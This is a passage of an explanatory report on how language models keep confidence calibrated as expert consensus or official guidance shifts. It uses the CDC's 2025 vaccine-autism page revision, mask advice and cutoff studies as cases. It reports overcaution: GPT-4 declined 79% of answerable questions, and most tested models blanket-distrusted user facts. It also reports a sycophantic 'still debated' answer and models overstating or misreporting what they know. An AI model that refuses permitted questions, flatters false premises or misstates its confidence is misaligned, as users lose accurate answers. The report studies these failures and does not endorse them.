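Zeng and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B to compare types of guideline revision, including changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, which are directly relevant to calibration. The model's answers kept outdated content for 10.7% of these changes, compared with 3.0% of newly added recommendations. After adjustment for differences such as text length and the years between versions, the odds of keeping outdated content were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength or certainty (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). The interval is wide because each percentage represents only about 16 answers, out of 149 changes and 541 additions.

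Additions are also an easy comparison, because a new recommendation leaves little old content to keep. Outdated content was almost as common when a guideline widened (10.6%) or narrowed (9.2%) the group of patients a recommendation covered. The model seems to have had trouble with edits to existing recommendations in general, including changes in certainty. Consensus drift is a change in certainty, since the claim stays the same and only the confidence changes.

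The models in this study did not state probabilities, so the effect on calibration has to be estimated. Suppose a revision lowers the right probability from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that keeps the old figure has an added Brier loss of 0.09. If it keeps 0.9 only 10.7% of the time and otherwise gives 0.6, the average added loss falls to about 0.01, a reduction of nearly 90%. This assumes that the search found the right text. Searches often miss that text or also return conflicting pages, which may explain why search agents had mixed results on TempoMed-Bench.

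Zeng and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help. They told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over conflicting older guidance.

| Qwen3-4B's answers | Standard prompt | Told to put new evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new guidance | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Fully incorporated the revision | 58.5% | 59.3% |

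The first three changes are larger than chance would readily explain, but the last is not. An instruction like this takes almost no effort to add and is probably worth including. It makes the model more likely to prefer the new text, but does little to help it apply every detail. Using it also means assuming that the newer text is better, which is reasonable for most revised guidelines but was badly wrong in at least one recent case.

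### When official guidance moves and experts do not

*Autism and Vaccines* (2024), a CDC page for the public, reported that no vaccine ingredient had been linked to autism. The CDC replaced the text on 19 November 2025. The revised page says the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not "evidence-based" because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

No new finding prompted the change. The main reviews that the CDC cites about infant vaccines date from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, so all were available when it published the earlier text. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, ordered the revision. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* describes him as a longtime anti-vaccine advocate. A spokesman for his department told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a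 link between vaccines and autism. The department had already begun its own research into the causes of autism. By August 2026 Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link to vaccines, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

Professional bodies rejected the CDC's new wording. *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026) reports that Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called the link between vaccines and autism a harmful myth and demanded that the CDC stop spreading false claims. A week after the change, a group of national autism and disability organizations also called the link false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). WHO restated in December that there is no link, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas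 en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026). These responses aren't surveys, so they don't measure what share of experts reject the link, but they show no sign that expert opinion followed the CDC.

A target based on the official guidance on this page therefore changed, while a target based on expert opinion did not. If a developer used CDC guidance in an audit, a model trained in 2024 that correctly rejects a link between vaccines and autism would look stale, and updating it to match the guidance would make it less accurate. Suppose the right probability that vaccines cause autism is 0.01 and the developer converts "not ruled out" to 0.3. The update would then add 0.084 to the model's expected Brier loss.

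The phrase "not ruled out" is compatible with any probability above zero. WHO used almost the same words in July 2020 about short-range aerosol transmission, which it accepted as important nine months later. The CDC used them about a link between vaccines and autism, which researchers had tested many times. Rubio describes a large 2019 study of children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, which found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. A model can't distinguish these two situations by the wording alone.

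The CDC's best argument is about vaccines other than MMR, which has been the subject of most research on vaccines and autism. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence on diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines inadequate to accept or reject a link. But inadequate evidence doesn't mean a 50% chance of a link, because a claim can be improbable before anyone has tested it thoroughly. A large Danish study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminum, which include several infant vaccines. The CDC cites this study but disputes the result, pointing to figures in its supplementary tables.

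Retrieval systems often split a page into short passages, so a search could return one passage without the others. This is a particular problem here because the passages on the CDC's page conflict. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", still stands above the new text, with an asterisk. In a footnote, the CDC at first explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. In July 2026 it replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Owermohle (2026), in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website*, reports that Cassidy welcomed the edit as a sign of good faith while his committee was considering a new CDC director. Further down the page, the CDC acknowledges that past reviews found high-strength evidence of no association between MMR and autism,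 though it criticizes the underlying studies.

### How one chatbot handled the revision

The only published test of a chatbot on the revised page appears to be CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. America.gov, which the White House launched in autumn 2026, answers from about 29,000 government websites. A reporter asked it 37 questions, which provide examples but are too few to estimate error rates reliably.

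On vaccines and autism, the chatbot first said that "CDC pages currently do not all say the same thing". It quoted the revised page and other CDC pages on which the agency still reports no link. It also pointed to health officials in New York and Colorado who consider the new wording inconsistent with the research. Then it told the reporter that it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine. This accurately described the government's websites and gave the reader some reason to doubt the revision. But a parent who wanted to know whether vaccines cause autism would not have gotten a clear answer.

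When the reporter also asked how it chooses between sources, the chatbot replied that it prefers the agency responsible for a program and, after that, the most recent official source. This description fits its answers about the hepatitis B vaccine, though a model may describe its own rules inaccurately. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending a dose for every newborn. In March 2026 a federal judge paused that decision, which restored the earlier recommendation, and the government appealed. The reporter asked about the newborn dose in three ways, and the chatbot relied on the December page and never mentioned the court order.

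### Which sources to rank first

Ranking sources by date is easy to automate, but a page's date is a poor guide to the age of its evidence. WHO's December 2025 statement was newer than the CDC's November revision, so at the end of that year a system that relied on the latest source would have rejected the link. In July 2026 the CDC changed its footnote, which made its page the newer of the two, though the edit contained no new research.

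A better way to treat an official revision is to ask how much it should change the probability of the claim. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the revision if the claim is true ÷ chance of the revision if it is false)

Suppose a model gave a claim a probability of 1% before an agency revised its page in the claim's favor. If the agency revises its pages only after careful review, the revision might be 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability would rise to about 17%. If the agency's leaders would have made the change whatever the evidence, the probability stays at 1%. These figures are invented, but Kennedy's earlier views and the absence of new studies suggest that the CDC's revision is close to the second case. Ten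 websites that repeat a CDC statement add almost no evidence beyond the statement itself, so a model shouldn't count them as ten sources.

Another option is to retrieve from a fixed list of trusted bodies, though many American health professionals have already changed which bodies they rely on. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *CDC webpage update includes false autism claims, fueling confusion* suggests sending people to WHO, the American Academy of Pediatrics or the Vaccine Education Center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians no longer feel able to direct families to the CDC, and that some have begun writing their own guidance.

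That list would work well for vaccines and autism, but a fixed list can become outdated, just as a calibration target can. For most of 2020, when aerosol scientists had the better case, a system that ranked WHO first would have given too low a probability to the claim that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Ranking professional societies first would not have settled the question either, because infection specialists and aerosol scientists disagreed.

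For questions about what is true, it is probably better to rank the underlying evidence first and treat a change in official wording as a reason to look for new studies. A search prompted by the CDC's revision would have found no new studies supporting it, so the model could have kept its old confidence. A search on airborne transmission in July 2020 would have found outbreak reports and the scientists' open letter, which would have justified raising the probability before WHO did. The drawback is that the model has to weigh the evidence itself. The headline conclusion of the 2023 Cochrane review on masks misled many human readers, and when there was only one revision to apply, the best model on ChronoEvo failed to apply it fully about a fifth of the time.

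Questions about official advice require a different ranking of sources. When a parent asks what the US government currently recommends for newborns, the system has to find the official recommendation and check that it is still in force. For the hepatitis B vaccine, that meant finding a court order as well as the latest CDC page.

### Whether to report a split

When retrieved sources disagree, the model can describe the disagreement, state a conclusion, or do both. Describing the disagreement can make a settled question seem open, even though it may look cautious. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. One response mentions various theories and calls the science complex and still debated. The paper classes this response as clearly sycophantic because it goes along with the user's false premise and never states the consensus.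 Its example of a well-calibrated response tells the user that scientists strongly reject the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud.

False balance may matter more when the public is already unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, but most chose "probably true" or "probably false". An answer that presents the CDC and the medical profession as two equal sides could presumably sway many people in that middle group.

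A model asked whether vaccines cause autism should mention the CDC's position. Otherwise, a user who has just read the CDC's revised page might conclude that the model's information is old, and would have no help in understanding the conflict. A good answer would reflect the research by giving the link a probability close to zero. It would also explain that WHO and the American Academy of Pediatrics reject the link, and that the CDC changed its wording in November 2025 without new evidence.

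When competent people disagree after examining the same evidence, the model's confidence should reflect that disagreement. In July 2020, a good answer about airborne transmission of COVID-19 would have given WHO's view that ordinary aerosol spread was undemonstrated, described the objections in the scientists' open letter, and stated a probability well short of certainty in either direction. A designer should therefore have the model check, before it reports a split, whether experts disagree about the evidence or an official page does not match it.

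## Dating and discounting stated confidence

When the user has turned search off, or a search finds nothing useful, a model can still report how old its view is and adjust its stated probability for the chance that expert opinion has changed. This can make an old view less misleading, though it doesn't supply the current expert opinion.

### Saying whose view it is and how old

Readers can learn from a dated hedge whose view the model is reporting, as of what date, and how likely that view is to have changed since. Suppose that in July 2020 someone asks a model with a March 2020 training cutoff whether healthy people should wear masks in public. It could answer in any of these ways.

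| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Confident and undated | "No. Healthy people do not need to wear masks in public." |
| Vague and undated | "Views on masks vary and advice can change, so please consult a health professional." |
| Dated | "As of March 2020, the CDC and WHO said that healthy people did not need masks. The virus was new and masks were scarce, so there is perhaps an even chance that this advice has changed by now. Please check the latest guidance." |

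The confident answer fairly summarizes the advice in March. By July both bodies recommended masks in some public settings, so a reader then gets the opposite of the current advice and has no reason to doubt the answer.

The vague answer isn't wrong, but it would fit almost any health question at any time. The reader doesn't learn what anyone recommended, or whether advice on masks is more likely to have changed than advice on handwashing.

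Everything in the dated answer is still true in July. A reader who has heard about the CDC's April recommendation can tell that it came later and should replace the model's answer. Someone who hasn't heard about it has a specific reason to check. But the answer doesn't give the current advice, and a person who reads only the first sentence may still be misled. When a change is likely, it may be better to put the warning first.

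A date matters most when the reader wouldn't think to ask for it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model relied on outdated US workplace standards, which allow higher levels, and gave no sign that its information might be old. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The model could at least have hedged by stating whose standard it was using and from what year.

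### Current instructions on cutoffs

Developers can address knowledge cutoffs in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model the current date and a cutoff of the end of June 2026. Under these instructions, the model should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone today. For current news, it should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant, but also warn the user wherever its knowledge "could be superseded".

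These instructions handle the date well, but they don't ask the model to say whose view it is reporting or to estimate the chance of a change. Almost any scientific claim could be superseded, so the model has to decide for itself how likely a change must be to deserve a warning.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) comes closer to a dated hedge on one subject. In June 2026, after Claude Opus 5's training cutoff, Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls. In the prompt, Anthropic describes the suspension, warns that the situation may have changed since, and tells Claude Opus 5 to look for newer information. It also asks for brief caveats and, on questions about politicians, plain statements of settled facts and broad consensus, both of which should discourage needless warnings.

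Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists each model's cutoff and warns that Claude may not know about later events. Readers could easily miss how this warning applies to shifts in expert consensus, because someone who asks whether masks work probably doesn't think of it as a question about recent events. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, more generally lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

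No published study appears to have tested whether people check a claim more often after a cutoff warning, or whether they learn to skip the warning after seeing it many times. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by showing each of the three mask answers to a different group, then asking what people believe and whether they would look for newer advice.

### Discounting facts that expire

Researchers worked on adjusting the number before most current models existed. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced fact-duration prediction. A small language model reads a statement and estimates how long it will stay true, as a set of probabilities over 13 lengths of time. Zhang and Choi trained it on 11,708 facts of known duration from Wikidata. The system then multiplies its confidence in an answer by the chance that the fact still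 holds:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × S(t)

In their example, a system trained in 2018 answers two questions in 2021. It is 90% confident that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building. The predicted chance of a change within three years is 5%, so its confidence falls only to about 85%. It is also 80% confident that Pink sang the national anthem at the Super Bowl. Here the chance of a change is 90%, so its confidence falls to 8%. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by the chance that the fact has changed, but the example makes clear that Zhang and Choi meant the chance that it still holds.)

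The test used 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. For T5, an early language model that answered from memory, the discount cut expected calibration error from 0.27 to 0.13. Perfect knowledge of which answers had changed would have cut it to 0.12. For a system that looked up answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the error fell from 0.43 to 0.24. Giving that system a 2021 copy instead made its answers slightly more accurate but still left the error at 0.37.

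Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. To check this, Zhang and Choi lowered confidence by the same amount on every question, keeping the total reduction equal. This brought the error to 0.18 for T5 and 0.26 for the Wikipedia system, achieving 63% and 88% of the full improvement. The discount also left T5 no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 before and after. Nearly half the answers had changed, so almost any reduction would have brought confidence closer to accuracy. A uniform cut could easily make calibration worse on questions where little had changed.

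The method also doesn't account for how long a fact had already been true when the model was trained. This wouldn't matter if facts changed at a constant rate, but many change on a schedule. An Olympic host city announced years before the cutoff will be replaced sooner than one announced the day before it.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) estimates a shelf life for each kind of medical fact from how often it changed in patients' records. In an example about a melanoma patient, a blood pressure reading has a shelf life of 4 days, a treatment 98 days and a genetic mutation 3,847 days. A developer with dated surveys on many claims could similarly estimate a shelf life for each subject.

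### Questions with stable answers

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, asked only whether an answer can change. They collected 4,757 questions, mostly from real users of a chat assistant, and translated them to cover seven languages. Linguists labeled each question as either evergreen, meaning its answer stays the same, or mutable.

A small classifier trained on these labels averaged an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines how many items a classifier finds with how often it is right about them, and 1 is perfect. The best general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing. The models' own uncertainty was only weakly correlated with whether an answer could change (0.17 to 0.35).

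The classifier was less useful for adjusting confidence. Pletenev and colleagues added its output to five standard uncertainty measures for Llama 3.1 8B and tested on six datasets whether this better predicted which answers were correct. AUROC rose in 17 of the 30 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in six. On its own, the classifier's output predicted correctness no better than chance, which makes sense because a question with a permanent answer can still be very hard.

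Consensus drift poses a more basic problem for this approach. Whether masks slow the spread of a virus doesn't depend on what experts think, so a linguist could reasonably label the question evergreen. The classifier would then indicate that the model's answer needs no warning, even while expert opinion was changing fast. A developer would instead need labels that record whether expert opinion about the answer is likely to change.

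### A discount that works in both directions

Multiplying confidence by the survival probability makes sense when a new fact replaces an old one. Once a new governor takes office, the old governor's name is wrong, so the model's confidence in that name should fall towards zero as a change becomes more likely.

Contested claims are different because expert support for them can rise as well as fall. If only 20% of experts accepted a claim and their opinion has since changed substantially, support has probably risen. Multiplying 0.2 by a survival probability of 0.7 gives 0.14, which moves the model's confidence the wrong way. The discount also makes the model's probabilities inconsistent. It would reduce the probability of the opposite claim from 0.8 to 0.56, so the two would add up to 0.7 instead of 1.

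A better adjustment averages the old target with the target to expect if opinion has moved:

r = Sq + (1 − S)m

Here q is the old target, S is its survival probability and m is the expected target if opinion has moved. Zhang and Choi's discount is the special case in which m is zero. With this formula, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite always add up to 1.

| Old target q | S | m | Old target × S | Adjusted confidence r |
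|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32 |

Discounting has a real but modest benefit. In the second row, a model that keeps its old confidence of 0.2 has an expected added Brier loss of 0.3 × 0.4², or 0.048. A model that states 0.32 is slightly wrong if opinion has stayed the same and less wrong than before if it has moved. Its expected added loss is 0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.28², or about 0.034, which is 30% lower. The proportional reduction equals 1 − S if opinion either stays the same or moves to exactly m, and it is smaller if the destination is uncertain. For a claim with a 95% chance of survival, discounting would therefore reduce the expected added loss by at most 5%.

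A model should report the survey figure with its date and use the adjusted figure only to set its own confidence. If the old survey found 20% acceptance and a new one would find either 20% or 60%, a model that reports 32% acceptance is wrong in both cases. It could instead say, "In the 2024 survey, 20% of experts accepted this. Allowing for what may have changed since, I'd put the chance that it's true at about 30%."

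### Choosing S and m

Developers can estimate S from how long similar targets have lasted, but the right value also depends on circumstances. Advice on masks might stay the same for years, then reverse within weeks of an outbreak. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) tested whether, when the context shifts, models revise their estimate of how soon an answer will change. Even Gemma 3 27B, the best of the models tested at judging how often answers change, did this poorly. Developers are probably safer setting S themselves than asking the model for it.

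The value of m is harder to choose because it requires a guess about which way opinion has moved. If opinion is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, m equals q and the formula leaves the model's confidence unchanged. A dated hedge is still useful then, because readers can see from it that the figure is less secure than it looks.

If the original experts weighed the evidence well, later changes in their confidence should have no predictable direction, because experts who expect new studies to lower their confidence have a reason to lower it now. The first row of the table fails this test. If the probability has a 30% chance of falling to 0.4, it would have to rise to 1.11 in the other 70% of cases to average 0.9, which is impossible. The adjustment to 0.75 is therefore justified only if 0.9 was too high from the start.

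Some targets were probably too high or too low from the start. A developer who turns an official recommendation into a probability near 1 may be recording more confidence than the issuing body had. The share of experts who accept a claim can also move predictably, because some experts are slower than others to respond to a trial that is already public. In these cases the developer has a reason to set m above or below q. Without such a reason, the adjustment can increase the loss. If the developer guesses 0.6 for m in the second row but the right value is 0.1, the model will state 0.32 when it should state 0.17. This adds about 0.02 to the loss, while leaving the target at 0.2 would have added only 0.001.

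### Finding the right date

Both remedies require knowing how old the model's view is, and models are unreliable on this point. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. The table shows results for four models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Cutoff according to the model | Cutoff according to the developer | When answers got worse |
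|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |

The date GPT-OSS-120B gives for its own views would make them look two years older than they are, while the developer's date would make them look almost a year too recent. Claude Sonnet 4 has no single correct date. Its average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023 and to 0.05 at the end of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different phases of training.

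The effective cutoff can also depend on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on US financial facts such as stock prices and inflation. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, about two years earlier than the final drop on news questions, but it still claimed to know the answers for another seven quarters. GPT-5 was underconfident. It answered 76% of the questions correctly on a subset that excluded easy guesses, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set.

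Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were an earlier date. GPT-5 then reported prior knowledge of 1% of the outcomes, down from 39%, but its accuracy barely changed (75%, down from 76%). The instruction changed how the model described its answers but not the information behind them, so a reply that includes the words "as of March 2020" may still reflect a later view.

Training text mixes statements from different dates. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on text that says LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and other text that says he plays for the Lakers. If the text is undated, the model may end up with low confidence in either team. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that small versions of OLMo 2, an open model, also mixed dates in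 their answers to 18 recurring questions. Some answers were current at the training cutoff, while others were years older.

Dhingra and colleagues trained a model on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with the year at the start of each passage. On questions about 2019 and 2020, it had an F1 score of 22.2 out of 100, compared with 19.8 for a model trained on the same articles without dates. It did better by carrying forward facts that had not changed, and neither model predicted any that had. The dated model's confidence also fell faster for facts that had changed in the past, as a good discount should. A further test of whether its uncertainty grew fastest on questions whose answers were likely to change gave promising results, but used only 86 handwritten questions.

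All these tests used facts such as which team a player belongs to. A developer can date a calibration target more easily, because the survey or guideline behind it has a known date. If a model has a June 2026 cutoff but learned its confidence in a claim from a 2024 survey, the model should give 2024 as the date when it hedges.

### Warning only where it helps

Models can easily overdo this kind of caution. Zhang and Choi gave their questions to GPT-4, which declined to answer 86% of them. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% (about 130) of those whose answers had not.

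More recent models show a similar pattern. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tested 11 models on whether a months-old fact about a user was still safe to assume. Ten answered no almost every time, whether or not the wording suggested the fact was temporary. Each answer may be sensible by itself, but together they don't help anyone decide which facts to recheck.

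If a model adds "this may have changed" to every answer, readers can't tell which answers are likely to have changed. The warning would be useful in an answer about masks in spring 2020 but nearly useless in one about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Readers who see it on both may doubt the settled claim or ignore the warning on the unsettled one.

A developer can use the expected loss from an old target, (1 − S) × d², to decide which claims need a warning. Suppose the developer requires one whenever this loss is above 0.01. For smoking and lung cancer, S might be 0.999 and d might be 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.0008 and no warning. For masks in March 2020, S and d might both be 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.125, far above the threshold. These values are guesses, but an audit can test them. If many of the claims on which consensus shifted carried no warning, the threshold is too high or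 the survival estimates are too optimistic.

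## Replacing the target and retraining

A team that can retrain its model can replace a stale target instead of working around it. Once an audit has shown which claims experts now judge differently, the team can collect new targets of the same kind, switch to a kind that drifts less, or replace each stored number with a rule for finding it. The team then has to check that retraining changed the model's confidence, because a model can learn new facts and keep its old confidence.

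### Collecting the same target again

The simplest choice is to repeat the original survey and train on the new figure. The target still means the same thing, so the team can compare the new model with the old one claim by claim. But the new figure starts to go out of date as soon as the team collects it, so the team has to pay for the survey and the training run repeatedly.

A short calculation gives a sensible interval between surveys. Let c be the cost of surveying one claim, λ the chance per year that opinion changes, and d the size of the change. Let V be the amount the developer would pay to remove one unit of Brier loss for a year. If the developer surveys every T years, and changes are rare within that time, the chance that the target is wrong averages about λT/2. The yearly cost is then

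c/T + Vλd²T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (Vλd²))

Suppose a survey costs $2,000 per claim and V is $100,000. A claim with a 10% yearly chance of moving by 0.7 needs a new survey about every 11 months, while one with a 20% yearly chance of moving by 0.2 needs one about every 27 months. The first claim changes half as often but needs surveying about two and a half times as often. These figures are invented, but the interval varies with the inverse square root of V, so a fourfold error in V changes the interval only twofold. Surveying more often than the team retrains brings little benefit.

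Repeating the survey can't correct a source that was slow or mistaken to begin with, as WHO was on airborne transmission in 2020.

### Switching to questions that resolve

Outcomes are the obvious target to switch to because they are the only one of the five kinds that never drift once they are known. Training on them works well for news events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026. For each question, they gave the model GPT-OSS-120B articles published before a cutoff date, had it output a probability, and used a proper scoring rule to reward it based on what happened.

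Training with the Brier score cut the model's average Brier score on 965 held-out questions from 0.186 to 0.165, and its expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. A forecaster who always predicted 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved to yes, would have had a Brier score of about 0.204.

Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score produced the lowest calibration error, 0.043. A rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0.5 left the error at 0.095, barely below the untrained model's, although such a rule might seem suited to contested claims. They trained most versions only once, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

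These methods cover few contested claims because they need questions whose answers can be scored. Xu et al. define an event question as one with a resolution criterion and a resolution date, so the mask claim, which has no resolution date, would not qualify. They also leave out studies that estimate the effects of past actions. Turtel and colleagues dropped every question they could not resolve unambiguously and used only questions about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead.

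A developer can write related questions that do resolve. "Will WHO recommend masks for the public by the end of June 2020?" resolved to yes on 5 June, but it only tests whether the model can predict official guidance. "Will the Bangladesh trial find fewer infections in the villages given masks?" comes closer to testing the claim itself. Training on many questions about unpublished trials might teach a model how much confidence early evidence deserves. But Turtel and colleagues tested only news events, so it is a guess that this skill would carry over to causal claims.

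Evidence ratings are a weaker alternative because they don't exist until someone writes a systematic review. Switching targets also changes what the number means, so the team can no longer tell from the figures alone whether expert opinion has changed.

### Defining the target as a rule

A developer can define the target as "the share of experts who agree at the time of the question" instead of storing "20%". This definition stays correct when expert opinion changes, but any number the model has memorized still becomes outdated.

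To train a model on such a rule, the developer could pair each claim with dated surveys. In one training example, the model would read a survey in which 20% of experts accepted the claim, and in another, a later survey in which 90% did. The correct answer would match the survey in each example, so the model would have to learn to read the current figure instead of memorizing one number. This method requires repeated surveys for training and a search that reliably finds the latest survey when a user asks.

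Often the search will find no recent survey. Under the rule, the model's best answer is then a forecast of what a survey would find, which the discount Sq + (1 − S)m estimates. A question such as "What share of this panel will accept the claim next June?" has an answer on a known date, so the developer can treat expert opinion as an outcome target and score the forecast against the next survey. With enough repeated surveys, a developer could train a model to predict consensus drift directly.

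The rule still has to specify which experts it means, since "experts" alone could refer to aerosol scientists or infection specialists, for example. Naming an official body removes that ambiguity, but a target defined as "whatever the CDC currently states" would have changed when the agency changed its page on vaccines and autism.

### Measuring consensus from the literature

Surveys of experts are rare, so a developer might instead have a model read what the experts publish. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* on high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity without resistance at temperatures too high for the standard theory to explain. Physicists have argued about the reason for decades.

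The researchers started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, almost 18,000 papers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) on nine proposed mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one.

The consensus drift in the scores matches the known history of the field. Early papers mostly favored the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After physicists discovered copper-oxide superconductors in the late 1980s, support split among several rival mechanisms, many of which are still in contention.

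Cheng and colleagues also repeated the scoring on 50 randomly chosen papers with reworded prompts, different settings and other OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and the largest differences came from changing the model. This is evidence that the method is stable, but it could still be inaccurate, because several models could misread a paper in the same way. The researchers judged accuracy mainly by whether the patterns agreed with what specialists already believed, and did not compare them with a survey of physicists.

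Using these scores as calibration targets would raise several problems. The scale has no score for opposing a mechanism, so a paper that argues against one can be scored the same as an irrelevant paper. Scientists also seldom write papers to repeat what they all accept, so a count of papers shows what they are working on better than what they believe. Copper oxides have the largest literature in this collection, so a total over all materials would mostly reflect that family.

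The new target also depends on how the evidence is weighted. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and to newer research techniques. A technique introduced 20 years ago counted about 37% as much as a new one (e^(−0.05 × 20)). For some materials, this weighting noticeably changed which mechanisms appeared to have the most support, and other weights would be just as defensible.

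Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, or supportive citations from critical ones. The researchers also chose papers by their long-term citations, so a reconstructed target for 1990 would depend partly on what physicists came to value later. For now, a developer could more safely use a method like this to notice that a field's views are shifting, and then survey the experts.

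### Whether to follow the evidence or opinion

With any of these replacements, the developer still has to decide whether the model's own confidence should follow the evidence or what people believe about it. A target based on evidence doesn't change just because an agency rewrites a web page. But someone has to judge the evidence, and outsiders can't easily check the result. Two careful reviewers of the mask trials might choose confidence targets of 0.5 and 0.8 without either making an identifiable mistake. If the developer does the review, one company's judgement determines the confidence that all of its users see.

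Anyone can check an opinion-based target by repeating the survey. It also draws on many people, some of whom know things a reviewer would miss. But opinion moves with fashion and politics as well as evidence. The target could also become circular if experts form their views with the help of models trained on the previous survey.

A source with smaller errors should get more weight. Suppose a developer's reading of the evidence is typically off by 0.2 and a survey of experts by 0.1. If the errors are independent and neither source is biased, weighting each source in inverse proportion to its squared typical error minimizes the expected Brier loss of the average. The survey gets 80% of the weight and the developer's reading 20%. If politics or the survey's age raises its typical error to 0.4, the weights reverse. In practice the errors will be correlated, because the experts and the developer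 read many of the same studies, so averaging helps less than this calculation suggests.

People who disagree about the right target may disagree mainly about whether experts make larger errors than a developer or model would make in reading the evidence. People who remember WHO's position on airborne transmission will put more weight on the evidence. Others remember how many readers misunderstood the Cochrane review on masks, and so have reason to doubt that a developer or model will read the evidence better than specialists do.

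In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic puts evidence and reasoning ahead of "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to, and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

Other passages limit how Claude should use that freedom. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that it could make their opinions more alike. Together, these passages suggest that Claude should base its confidence on the evidence and then help users weigh the question for themselves. Anthropic also says it may write more specific guidelines, such as on how to weigh search results of differing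 reliability. These could affect answers about a disputed official page more than the general principle does.

OpenAI's published policy is more general on this point. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Under the principle "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asks its models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda. People could still disagree about which answer is objective when an official body's position conflicts with the evidence.

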